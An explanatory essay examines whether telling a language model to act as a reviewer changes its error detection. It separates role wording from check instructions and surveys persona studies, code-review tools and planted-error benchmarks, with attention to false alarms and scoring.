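# Does telling a language model to act as a reviewer change what it detects?

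## What a reviewer instruction is and what it could change

A language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question or comment on a report or computer code. Many people now use these models to check work, and often begin by assigning the model an identity, such as "you are a critical reviewer" or "act as an auditor". A *reviewer instruction* is any text that tells a model to check work, including the identity and all the directions that come with it. The *role wording* is the identity alone. A *check instruction* is a direction to make a specific comparison, such as "compare each number in the abstract with the tables".

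It is hard to tell whether such an instruction helps a model find more errors, because a model that has only become harsher, or quicker to object, also makes more complaints. Published prompts add to the difficulty by combining the role with other instructions. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool, Claude Code, includes a sample code reviewer. Its prompt opens with "You are a senior code reviewer" and continues with a checklist, which includes duplicated code, exposed passwords and missing input checks, and an order of priority for the findings. A programmer who installs it and gets useful comments cannot tell whether the role of senior reviewer or the checklist produced them.

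### Where people use reviewer roles

The simplest use of a reviewer instruction is to check a draft. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current models, the most common way to chain requests is to have Claude write a draft, review it against criteria and then refine it.

Code review is the use with the most tooling built around it. When a programmer proposes a change (a "pull request"), Anthropic's Code Review service runs several agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools. Each looks for a different class of problem, and a verification step then tries to remove false positives. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Better detection could explain that rise, but so could a greater tendency to comment. OpenAI's reviewer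 has a higher threshold for commenting. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, it flags only issues labeled P0 or P1 on GitHub, meaning high-priority risks.

Models also grade other models' output. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers inserted errors into papers, had AI systems review them, and had another model judge whether each review comment identified the inserted error.

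Agents also check other agents, but whether an instruction to do so helps may depend on the model. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends separate verifier agents that start without the history of the work, because they "tend to outperform self-critique". In contrast, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends deleting instructions such as "use a subagent to verify", because that model already checks its own work and the instruction uses extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) without improving quality.

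### One error under two requests

Here is an invented summary of a trial at a clinic:

> The clinic sent a reminder to 120 patients, and 90 of them (75%) kept their appointment. Of the 80 patients who got no reminder, 48 (60%) kept theirs. The reminder group's attendance was 25 percentage points higher.

The last figure is wrong. The difference between 75% and 60% is 15 points.

Suppose a model receives this text with the request "please comment on this summary", and replies that the writing is clear and that adding the dates of the trial would be useful. In a new conversation, the model receives the same text and request, preceded by "act as a critical reviewer". At least four things could happen, alone or together.

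The reply may become harsher without changing in any other way. It now describes the missing dates as a serious weakness and the prose as merely adequate, but still omits the subtraction error.

The instruction may instead make the model object more readily to everything. It would then call the 25 points doubtful, but it would also call the 15 points in the corrected summary doubtful, so the first objection wouldn't show that it had detected the error.

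Most people who write such prompts hope the model will better separate faulty work from clean work. They want it to object to the 25 and leave the 15 alone, when it would have let both pass under the neutral request.

The model may also have detected the mistake the first time but left it out, perhaps because it treated "please comment" as a request for notes on style. In that case, the reviewer role changes what the model reports but not what it detects.

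Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes something close to this last case to explain why developers might see fewer reported bugs after switching to a model that is better at finding them. If the prompt contains phrases like "be conservative" or "don't nitpick", the model may investigate just as thoroughly, identify the bugs, and then leave out those it judges not to meet that standard. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering in a separate step. The guide gives no counts, so this is a developer's account of its own product, not a measurement. But it suggests that a reviewer instruction can either increase or reduce what a model reports. A model told to act as an "experienced, measured auditor" might well report less than one given no role.

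Demonstrations of role prompting rarely separate these effects. An older, undated Anthropic guide shows two replies from Claude to a request to analyse a software contract for risks. Without a role, Claude notes that the contract caps damages at $500 and concludes that the agreement "seems standard". When the prompt opens with "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company", Claude calls the same cap "grossly inadequate" and recommends rejecting it. Claude found the cap both times but judged it differently. However, the second prompt also includes the detail that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure, which is a good reason to worry about a $500 cap regardless of the role. The replies also differ on who owns the company's modifications to the software. In the first, the company retains ownership, while in the second, the vendor gains joint ownership. These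 are hard to reconcile, and because the guide shows a placeholder instead of the contract, readers can't tell which reply was more accurate.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

One faulty summary is not enough to show which effect occurred. A tester needs many faulty items and many *clean items*, which someone has verified to be free of the errors in question. Testers often insert the errors themselves (*planted errors*) so that they know the correct findings in advance. Flagging a faulty item is a hit, passing it is a miss, and flagging a clean item is a false alarm.

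The counts below are invented. They show how a model might do on 50 faulty and 50 clean summaries.

| Request and its effect | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Clean items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| Reviewer role, harsher wording only | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| Reviewer role, readier to flag everything | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Reviewer role, better separation | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 |

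Somebody who tested only the faulty summaries would see hits go from 20 to 35 in both of the bottom rows and would announce the same improvement twice. The false alarms are what distinguish them. (Researchers speak of *sensitivity*, how well a reviewer tells faulty from clean work, and *criterion*, how much evidence it needs before it flags.)

The table has no separate row for errors that the model had registered but did not report. If it left them out because they seemed minor, reporting them adds hits and few false alarms, so the counts look like better separation. If it left them out because its confidence was low, some will be false alarms, and the counts look more like readiness to flag. Determining whether the model had registered an error at all requires other evidence, such as results from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from the numbers a model computes while producing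 its answer.

Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes how OpenAI evaluated its own code reviewer on the same two questions, which it calls "coverage" and "restraint". Coverage is whether the reviewer flags the violations it should, and restraint is whether it avoids needless findings on clean changes and valid exceptions.

Restraint matters because a person or another agent acts on the flags. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran a reviewer over 15 coding tasks that were already resolved. The reviewer raised issues in 8 of them. In six it asked for more tests, and in two it raised what Imbue classed as real issues or potential edge cases. Most of the follow-up changes did no harm, but one went beyond what the reviewer had raised and broke working code. The 8 cases should not all be counted as false alarms, because a resolved task has not necessarily been verified clean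 and a request for a test is not exactly a claim of error.

A reviewer that raises false alarms can also look nearly harmless if the answering model ignores most of them. In the experiments of *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered, another reviewed, and the first could then revise. A poor reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The answering model kept its original answer in 15 of those cases and changed it in the other 3, and all 3 became wrong. In the same study, models that reviewed their own answers had the highest detection rate of any arrangement, but final accuracy did not improve.

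A further complication is that nobody has a full list of the errors in real work. OpenAI tested a code reviewer against problems that people had already identified and found that a larger computing budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. It also acknowledged that this kind of test cannot show whether the reviewer is correct when it raises something new.

### Two meanings of "role"

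The word "role" already has a technical use in this field, as the label on each message in a chat. Someone typing into a chat window sees a conversation, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains how software converts one into the other. The software takes the list of labeled messages, adds special markers to show the structure of the chat, and joins everything into a single sequence. For many models, it then adds a marker meaning that an assistant reply comes next. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

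The label on each message is its *message role*. A system message usually comes first and tells the model how to behave. User messages contain what the person typed, assistant messages contain the model's replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, adds a developer role for whoever builds the application and reserves the system role for OpenAI itself. It also ranks messages by role. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages, while tool output and quoted text have no authority of their own. If the document under review contains an order to approve the work, the model should therefore not follow it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet follow the specification fully.

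A reviewer role is an identity that the content of a message assigns, which is different from the message role. One of Hugging Face's examples uses both. A message whose role is "system" tells the model that it is "a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate". When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answers in pirate dialect that the number is none. The pirate identity affects the style of the whole reply but presumably not the number.

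Anyone testing a reviewer prompt has to choose whether to put the role wording in the system message or the user message, and how to present the work under review. Anthropic's older guide put the role in the system message and everything else in the user message, whereas its sample code reviewer keeps identity and checklist together in the system prompt. The work can be pasted into a user message, read from a file by a tool, or placed in an assistant message. In an assistant message, it looks like something the model wrote, although OpenAI allows developers to insert assistant messages that the model never produced. Each arrangement gives the model a different sequence to continue, so two tests with identical role wording may not be testing quite the same thing.

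### Whether a role could improve detection at all

The argument in favour is that a model continues the text it is given, and the role wording is part of that text. Lawyers' memos on contracts focus on different clauses than friendly summaries do, and a model has learned from plenty of both, so the words "general counsel" may make it more likely to use the relevant legal knowledge. Anthropic once made a similar claim, listing "enhanced accuracy" among the benefits of roles and suggesting that a data scientist and a marketing strategist might see different things in the same data. A role might also direct the model's attention. A model that would have treated the clinic summary as a piece of prose might do the subtraction when told to review it.

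Sceptics reply that "critical reviewer" adds no information about the work, since the 75 and the 60 were already on the page and the model could already subtract. On this view, the role can change only the tone and length of the answer and how readily the model objects. The repository rules that Srikanth describes, by contrast, do carry information. One warns that another product depends on the exact name of a certain notification, which no reviewer could learn from a one-line renaming that compiles. OpenAI's reviewer recovered 98% of the required findings with such rules, against 58.3% without them. That gain is not evidence for role wording, which supplies no comparable fact.

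I think the sceptical argument proves too much, however. -->

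## Separating the reviewer role from the instructions that come with it

An instruction can help a model find errors without adding information, by changing what the model does with the text. "Compare each number in the abstract with the tables" gives a model no fact that isn't already in the paper. But when Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, added instructions of this kind to a request for a peer review, two models went from finding 12.1% of the planted errors to 22.2%. By the sceptics' argument, these instructions shouldn't have helped either. Role wording might work in the same way, but most published prompts can't show whether it does, because they combine the role with many other instructions.

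### What a reviewer prompt contains

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) prints in full the core of a prompt used to search source code for security flaws. The prompt opens by calling the model "a world-class security researcher" with deep expertise in web applications and login systems. It then claims a track record of finding bugs that automated tools miss, such as race conditions, ways around a login check, and mistakes about which inputs to trust. These examples are presented as part of the researcher's biography, but they also tell the model where to look. Anyone who wants to test the role by itself would have to cut them first.

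The next part of the prompt is a hint about how likely errors are, namely that an automated scanner flagged these files and that many of its flags will be wrong and some will be right. This hint contains no guidance on how to find a flaw, but it could well change how readily a model reports one.

The check instructions make up most of the prompt. They include a table of about 27 vulnerability categories, a list of subtle ways to get past a login, and questions to settle before reporting anything, such as whether the program already makes the suspicious input safe. The prompt also contains a severity scale and ends with an output format.

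Output formats can affect the result. This one allows an empty list, but Alharbi's models had to fill in a form that called for itemised strengths and weaknesses, whether or not the paper had any weaknesses.

The security prompt doesn't demand harshness, as reviewer prompts commonly do ("be brutal", "don't hold back"). Such a demand is about the verdict, so it can lower a rating even when the model has found nothing new. Other prompts tell the model to distrust its own reasoning, or to explain every finding and propose a fix, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code.

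### Five versions of one prompt

A tester can measure the effect of the role by keeping the request the same and changing only the text before it. Suppose the request for the clinic summaries is "List any errors in this summary, or write 'none'." The table shows five versions of the prompt, with invented results for 50 faulty and 50 clean summaries.

| Version | Text added to the request | Hits | False alarms |
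|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | (nothing) | 20 | 5 |
| Role wording alone | You are a senior auditor of medical research. | 26 | 8 |
| Irrelevant role | You are a senior designer of garden furniture. | 25 | 8 |
| Check instruction alone | Recalculate every difference between two percentages. | 35 | 6 |
| Role and check together | The auditor sentence and the recalculation sentence | 36 | 9 |

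The top two rows show six extra hits for the auditor, but the furniture designer gets five of them too. Those five therefore come from something the two roles share, perhaps the extra words or the mention of seniority. Comparing the auditor with the designer isolates the reviewing identity, which adds only one hit, a difference indistinguishable from luck in a sample of 50.

The check instruction produces 15 more hits than the neutral request and one more false alarm. Most people who write reviewer prompts will include some checks anyway, so the useful comparison for them is between the bottom two rows, which show what the role adds once the check is there. In this example, it adds one hit and three false alarms. Without the check, it added six hits. A difference like that in the role's effect (statisticians call it an interaction) would suggest that the role had sometimes been prompting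 the model to do what the check spells out.

The neutral request, "Please comment on this summary," doesn't ask for errors, so adding "act as a critical reviewer" changes the task as well as the identity. A plain request for errors might have produced the same gain. All five versions should therefore state the same task and output format. Ideally, the check would also have its own control, an equally long instruction to do something irrelevant. Galea Curmi and Wilde list a length-matched control among the things they have yet to add to their experiments.

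Few studies run anything like the full set of conditions. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes having ChatGPT review programmers' code with a role and an instruction, first separately and then together, and reports that the combination worked best. But the criteria were format, actionability, fit to purpose and tone. Nobody counted the bugs the reviews caught, so the result concerns how useful they looked.

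Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, used the same crossed design for a different pair of factors. The task was to decide whether to follow the links in an email, using a dataset of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate messages. With two Gemini models, changing the framing in the system message had a much larger effect than changing it in the user message. GPT-4o mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails under a "security-first" persona and 97% under one that stressed efficiency. But the personas included more than an identity. A sample system prompt in the paper calls the model a security-focused assistant and then tells it to "err on the side of caution", which directly asks it to block more.

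### Expert roles and accuracy

Most research on role wording uses questions with known answers. This is useful here because a model that must choose one of four options can't raise its score by objecting more often. But answering a question about contract law is a different task from noticing that page 2 of a contract contradicts page 9.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions to models from four families, with and without each of 162 roles. The roles included family members and occupations, assigned in sentences such as "You are a lawyer". None did significantly better than the bare question, and some did worse. Telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. Choosing the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy considerably, but that figure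 means little, because with 162 attempts at a four-option question, some role will land on the right answer by luck. The methods the researchers tried for choosing the role in advance often did no better than picking at random. These results are dated, since the four families were FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and no one would choose those models for serious review work in late 2026.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. It judged roles by two standards. An expert role should at least not hurt performance, and a name or favourite colour should make no difference. Expert roles met the first standard in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, though many of those tasks showed no significant change. When Gemma-2-27B was given a narrowly specialised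 expert role, it did significantly worse in 22% of tasks, twice the share in which it improved.

The plain form, "You are an expert in biology", gave an average gain that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Roles did help on average when another model wrote one for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization. A role like that gives the answering model information about the question's topic. The equivalent for a code reviewer would be "you are an expert in race conditions", which is already partly an instruction about what to check. The benefit was still small, at about 0.8 percentage points for each step towards a more specialised expert.

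Irrelevant details such as "Your favorite color is green" lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Names or colours had a significant effect, usually a negative one, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so a typical name lowers performance by much less than 30 points, but the average drop was still significant. Larger models were no more robust. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

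An irrelevant role such as furniture designer can therefore change the model's performance. If the model does better as an auditor than as a furniture designer, that might be only because the designer role made it worse. So the test still needs the neutral request, and using several irrelevant roles is safer than using one.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a role may put a model into a mode of following instructions that interferes with recalling facts. On open-ended tasks, scored out of ten, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The same kind of sentence might therefore have opposite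 effects on reviewing code and reviewing documents, though the scores measure answer quality and reviewing wasn't among the tasks.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues also shows why the comparison should include an irrelevant role. For two models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, every role raised the scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever its supposed expertise. They conclude that most of the gain came from the longer prompt, which set off more reasoning. Comparing only "expert" with "no role" would have made the gain look like an effect of expertise.

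*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions of the kind people really ask. The model answered with no role, with a generic expert role, or with a role that software picked from a library of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers on five-point scales without being told which role, if any, had been used. Accuracy was 4.054 with no role and 4.052 with the generic expert. The generic expert role raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The roles picked by software moved both scores further in the same directions.

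With the best method of choosing a role, expert roles raised overall ratings slightly on requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.403, and by a little more in medicine and psychology. On questions asking for an explanation of a concept, ratings fell from 4.435 to 4.319. These changes are small, and a model's rating of accuracy is weaker evidence than an answer key. Still, they should worry anyone who judges a reviewer prompt by reading its output, because answers in an expert's voice came across as deeper but were rated no more accurate.

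The task in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to reviewing. Small models, none above 14 billion parameters, judged whether another model's solution to a problem was correct. Six system prompts, including a strict and a lenient one, changed the best judge's accuracy by no more than 0.55%. But the judges could see the correct answer, so much of their job was comparing answers, which leaves little for a role to improve. Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, since a strict judge that catches ten more wrong solutions but rejects ten more right ones gets the same score.

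Adding the plain sentence "you are an expert" has thus sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy, but only slightly, in models well behind the current best. None of these experiments tested whether a model told to act as a reviewer detects planted errors in a document differently from one not given that role.

### Adding checks to a review

Alharbi planted errors in documents, but varied the checks and kept the reviewing task the same. The study used 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose deadline fell after the end of both models' training data, and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. Some errors changed a number so that it contradicted the results, for example by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in only one place. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, added an invalid statistical claim, or described a figure wrongly. The evidence contradicting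 each error stayed in the paper, so a careful reader could have caught it.

Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, wrote the reviews, three for every combination of conditions. They saw either the text alone or the text with the figures. The ordinary prompt asked for a review, and the other prompt also told the models to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, compare statements about figures with the images, and confirm that each reference to a figure or table led to matching content.

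| Model and input | Errors found, ordinary prompt | Errors found, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

The gain appears in every row, and the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the checks, the models missed 78% of the errors. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, and Qwen found only about 1% to 3% of the contradictory numbers. The models also scored papers without planted errors more generously than human reviewers did. Working from the text alone, they gave every group, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

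The experiment isolates the effect of adding checks to a reviewing task. It can't show what the reviewing role contributed, because no version left it out. The checks also name the comparisons that would expose many of the planted errors. A sensible person would write them that way, but they might not help a model find errors that nobody thought to list.

The lack of data on false alarms is a bigger gap. In the table of experimental conditions, all six rows with clean papers use the ordinary prompt, and the checks appear only with papers that contain planted errors. The study therefore does not measure how often the same instruction would have led the models to report contradictions in papers that had none, and it cannot rule out a rise in false alarms. The scoring gives some protection, because a detection counted only if the review identified both the place and the nature of the error.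 (Pixtral-Large did this scoring, and Alharbi agreed with 92.1% of a sample of 63 decisions.) But a model that lists more supposed contradictions has more chances to name the real one, and these models did make things up. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had never received. Running the checks on the 55 unaltered originals, text only and three times with each model, would have meant 330 extra reviews in a study that produced 9,900.

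Results from security review also favour specific checks. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a system built from "prompt experts", each of which is a prompt for one class of security problem rather than a role. Replacing them all with a single question about whether a security issue exists cut the system's F1 score from 63.98% to 47.17%. F1 combines the share of real problems found with the share of flags that are correct, so flagging everything is a poor way to raise it, although a reviewer that flags very little can gain some F1 just by flagging more.

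*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise reports better detection when the prompt named particular types of vulnerability than when it asked an open question. Simple and advanced wordings of the same request did about equally well overall. For half of the models, the lowest-effort prompt produced the most findings, and Claude once returned 48 in a single report, so a long list did not indicate a good search. MiniMax was an exception, doing worst with the advanced specific prompt and best with a simple general one.

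Telling a model to make a specific check can also reduce detection, as it did in Litvak's phishing experiment. The most successful prompts told models to compare the domain of the sender's address with the domain in the link, and reached 93.7% detection with 3.8% false alarms. Litvak then tested emails from attackers who had registered a domain and used it in both the address and the link. Detection fell by as much as half, and the models' written reasoning often cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate. Some models that already did well under a general safety instruction lost up to 19 percentage points under the narrow one. Litvak suggests that the single named check replaced the several that these models had been making unprompted. A test of a check instruction should therefore include some errors that the instruction doesn't mention.

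Longer instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on classifying answers as accurate or not. Overall accuracy was 96.6% with a basic prompt and 96.0% with the most detailed one. With the detailed prompt, mistakes rose from 406 to 475 and the share that were lenient fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, so overly strict verdicts rose from about 76 to about 226.

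### A role bundled with everything else

Galea Curmi and Wilde compared their security prompt with a minimal one, which told the model to review source code for vulnerabilities without running anything, skip generated files, and report in a fixed format. Four models each reviewed about 150 files of a real product twice with each prompt. The product's flaws were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. A finding counted only if the model that made it confirmed it on re-examination, a different model confirmed it on review, and a working demonstration reproduced it.

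| Model | Confirmed findings, minimal prompt | Confirmed findings, engineered prompt | Share of false or unresolved reports, minimal prompt | Share of false or unresolved reports, engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3% | 20.8% |

These are averages of two runs. Three of the models reported more real flaws and a smaller share of their reports were bad, as we would expect if they had become better at telling real flaws from false ones. GLM-5.1 more than doubled its real findings, but its bad reports rose from roughly 5 to roughly 28 per run. GPT-5.5's improvement may be noise, since its two runs with the minimal prompt gave 88 and 72 findings.

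This is quite good evidence about the prompt as a whole, but it is no evidence about the words "world-class security researcher". The table of vulnerability categories could account for the extra findings, and the guidance on what not to report could account for the drop in bad ones. Some models may also have worked longer, as the cost of a GLM-5.1 run rose from about $13 to $71. The role might even have made the results worse, with the rest of the prompt making up for it. The minimal version wasn't entirely free of the role either, because the re-examination step, identical in both versions, begins by telling the model that it is a world-class security researcher.

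Galea Curmi and Wilde mainly studied the value of giving models a map of how the program's functions connect, and they acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate a single cause. Two more versions would help considerably to isolate one: the engineered prompt without its opening paragraph, and the minimal prompt with only the identity added.

### Critics and harsh evaluators

Some prompts have a model change roles partway through. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had six models answer a question as a helpful assistant and then, in the same reply, act as a critical evaluator who could revise the answer. Three of the four evaluators had a personality and a set of tools from law, ethics or psychology, while the "simple" one only reflected on the answer.

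According to the abstract, the same sceptical mechanisms improved truthfulness by 6.12% and worsened contextual reasoning by 6.10%. Both figures come from one model, Gemma 27B, with the psychological evaluator, a sceptic equipped to look for cognitive biases. On questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, this evaluator corrected 75 wrong answers and made 25 right ones wrong. On questions about short passages, designed to reveal stereotyping, it corrected 59 wrong answers and made 126 right ones wrong, 122 of them by switching to a neutral answer such as "cannot be determined".

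One of these passages describes two neighbours, one unemployed and the other an engineer at a large tech company. When asked which of them works as a developer, the model first chose the engineer. The evaluator then objected that engineers are not necessarily developers and withdrew the answer. This kind of doubt helps when the first answer is likely to be a popular myth, but it does harm when the passage supports that answer.

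The simple evaluator, which left out the psychological material, made almost no difference to Gemma 27B. On the passages, it corrected two answers out of 1,100 and spoiled one, and on the misconceptions the model gained 0.37 points. Llama 4 Scout improved more with the simple evaluator, gaining 2.27 and 3.06 points on the two tests. Those gains may not have come from the role, because no version gave a model a second look at its answer without also changing its role, and a second look might have been enough.

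Instructions to be harsh have been studied less carefully. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton asked GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to grade explanations by four models, including itself. Overton then added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair evaluator. Although the original prompt had already asked for "very critical" evaluations, average ratings fell on nearly every criterion. For coherence, the four models had scored between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5, too close to tell apart. Under the harsh prompt, they scored between 3.63 and 4.50, and GPT-OSS gave its own explanations the lowest score.

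The wider spread could mean that the grader had begun to detect real differences, or that it was exaggerating trivial ones. The ratings can't show which, because there was no answer key. A first test would have been to shuffle the sentences in some of the explanations and check whether those lost more points than the rest.

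## Building test items with known errors and known clean work

A tester who plants the errors has the answer key that Overton lacked. For the clinic summary, the tester can do this in a minute by changing the correct 15 percentage points to 25 and keeping both versions, one faulty and one clean. Longer documents leave more room for mistakes in the test material, and such a mistake can look just like a failure of the reviewer.

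### Making a matched pair

The test papers should be new to the model, because a model trained on a paper might recall the original figure instead of noticing that the altered one contradicts a table. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore used papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, all of which first appeared online after January 2025. Accepted papers should contain fewer serious mistakes of their own, which a model would get no credit for reporting. Recent dates don't fully rule out earlier exposure, since one of the five models tested had a training cutoff in March 2025, and developers don't promise that later stages of training leave out newer text.

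The tester then changes one thing and leaves the contradicting evidence in place, as Alharbi did. In the clinic summary, that evidence is the 75% and the 60%. If the tester also changed "48 (60%)" to "40 (50%)", the 25 would match the percentages. The summary would still misreport the trial, but it would contain no contradiction for a reviewer to find.

This rule is easy to break by accident. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists among its planted errors a galaxy count changed from 47279 to 47269 in one row of a table. It cites the abstract's total of about 290,000 as the contradicting evidence, but that figure is too rough to expose a difference of ten.

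Someone other than the person or model that planted an error should confirm, from the document alone, that it is real and that a careful reader could find it. Xi and colleagues had people check 118 errors that models had planted, and 110 were valid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a model to filter out harmless edits and apparent typos, then checked 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the whole set is like that sample, even a perfect reviewer would score only between 83% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous items are real errors.

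The difficulty of the errors also needs checking, because an error that every prompt catches, or that none catches, can't show a difference between two prompts. Paul Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers and discarded the first batch because models found them too easily. Xi and colleagues automated this step. After a model planted an error, they told the same model that the paper contained one, and discarded the item if the model found it. Only 7% of the errors planted by GPT 5 passed the filters. The best reviewer found 39.1% of the errors in the finished benchmark when allowed ten guesses per paper. That figure depends heavily on the filter, so it doesn't estimate the share of ordinary errors a model would find.

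The clean copy should match the faulty one in everything except the planted change. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested reviewers on pairs of correct and faulty modules, which are blocks of code describing a chip's circuits. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer, and showed each reviewer one version at a time because seeing both would have turned the review into a comparison.

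An answer key can also be wrong, so it is the first thing to check when every reviewer disagrees with it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a standard key for database questions that contains some wrong reference queries and rejects some right answers for giving names instead of ID numbers. Mahmud initially counted a module as faulty if it failed a simulated test. In six of the 120 pairs, the failure came from a quirk of the simulation and the module's logic was fine. Those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 bugs that the twelve models had supposedly missed. Once they were removed, only one module was still missed by all twelve models, and its specification did not match the reference version.

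### Planted and naturally occurring errors

Planting an error in clean work easily gives the tester a known location and a clean version to compare, but planted errors may not resemble the ones people and models actually make. Mahmud compared the two kinds on 42 designs, each with two faulty versions. One contained a real bug, written by a model that was trying to produce correct code, and the other had a single operator changed on purpose. Across twelve reviewers, the models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in only 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas the real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. Bugs written by people might be missed at a different rate.

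Testers also tend to plant errors that are easy to make, such as altered numbers. Paul Litvak also deleted text when he planted 100 errors in ten papers. At least one reviewing system caught 93 of them, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, the missing text included the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Such a deletion leaves nothing false in the paper, so a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A test with only altered numbers would not have revealed this weakness.

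Examples of natural errors come mostly from corrections and withdrawals. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses errors acknowledged by the papers' authors or in retraction notices. Its benchmark, SPOT, is small, and some true errors in its papers may be unlabeled. Withdrawal notes are more plentiful but often vague ("due to some mistakes"). The dataset in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) began with 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors, and a model classified only 2,190 of the notes as clearly specifying the error. These papers have no matching versions without the error. They also over-represent errors that somebody noticed, and older ones may have been in the tested model's training data along with the note.

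Planted errors are better than natural ones as the main test items for comparing two reviewer instructions, because only planted errors come with matched clean copies. But a gain on planted errors might not carry over to natural errors. A smaller set of natural errors, drawn from the kind of work the reviewer will be used on, can test whether it does.

### Scoring a hit

A reviewer can reject a faulty item for a reason unrelated to the fault. One of Mahmud's modules had an incorrect reset. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy, but they objected to a piece of valid syntax and never mentioned the reset. Scoring only the verdicts would count both responses as correct detections.

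Such hits were rare for strong reviewers, which cited the real defect in 94% of their 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules buggy and correctly explained only 41%. An instruction that makes a model object more often will produce more of these lucky hits, so a hit should count only if the reviewer names the right fault in the right place.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* counts an error as caught only if the comment quotes the altered passage, at least approximately, and a model gives the explanation at least 3 out of 5 for identifying the planted error. Xi and colleagues scored location alone but limited each reviewer to ten excerpts, none longer than the longest passage containing the error, so that a model could not succeed by highlighting the whole paper. Paul Litvak set no such limit. With its extra reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made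 704 comments on ten papers and caught 66 errors. At about 70 comments per paper, some of the matches may reflect the number of comments more than the model's ability to detect errors.

Models do most of this scoring, and people have to check them. Mahmud used two judging models, and both rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 points. Xi and colleagues compared their automatic scorer with 253 decisions on which two people had agreed. It differed on seven, and in six of those it credited a detection that the people had rejected. Zubeldia and colleagues checked 132 decisions about one paper and found that their judging models disagreed with the human on five, each time by being too generous.

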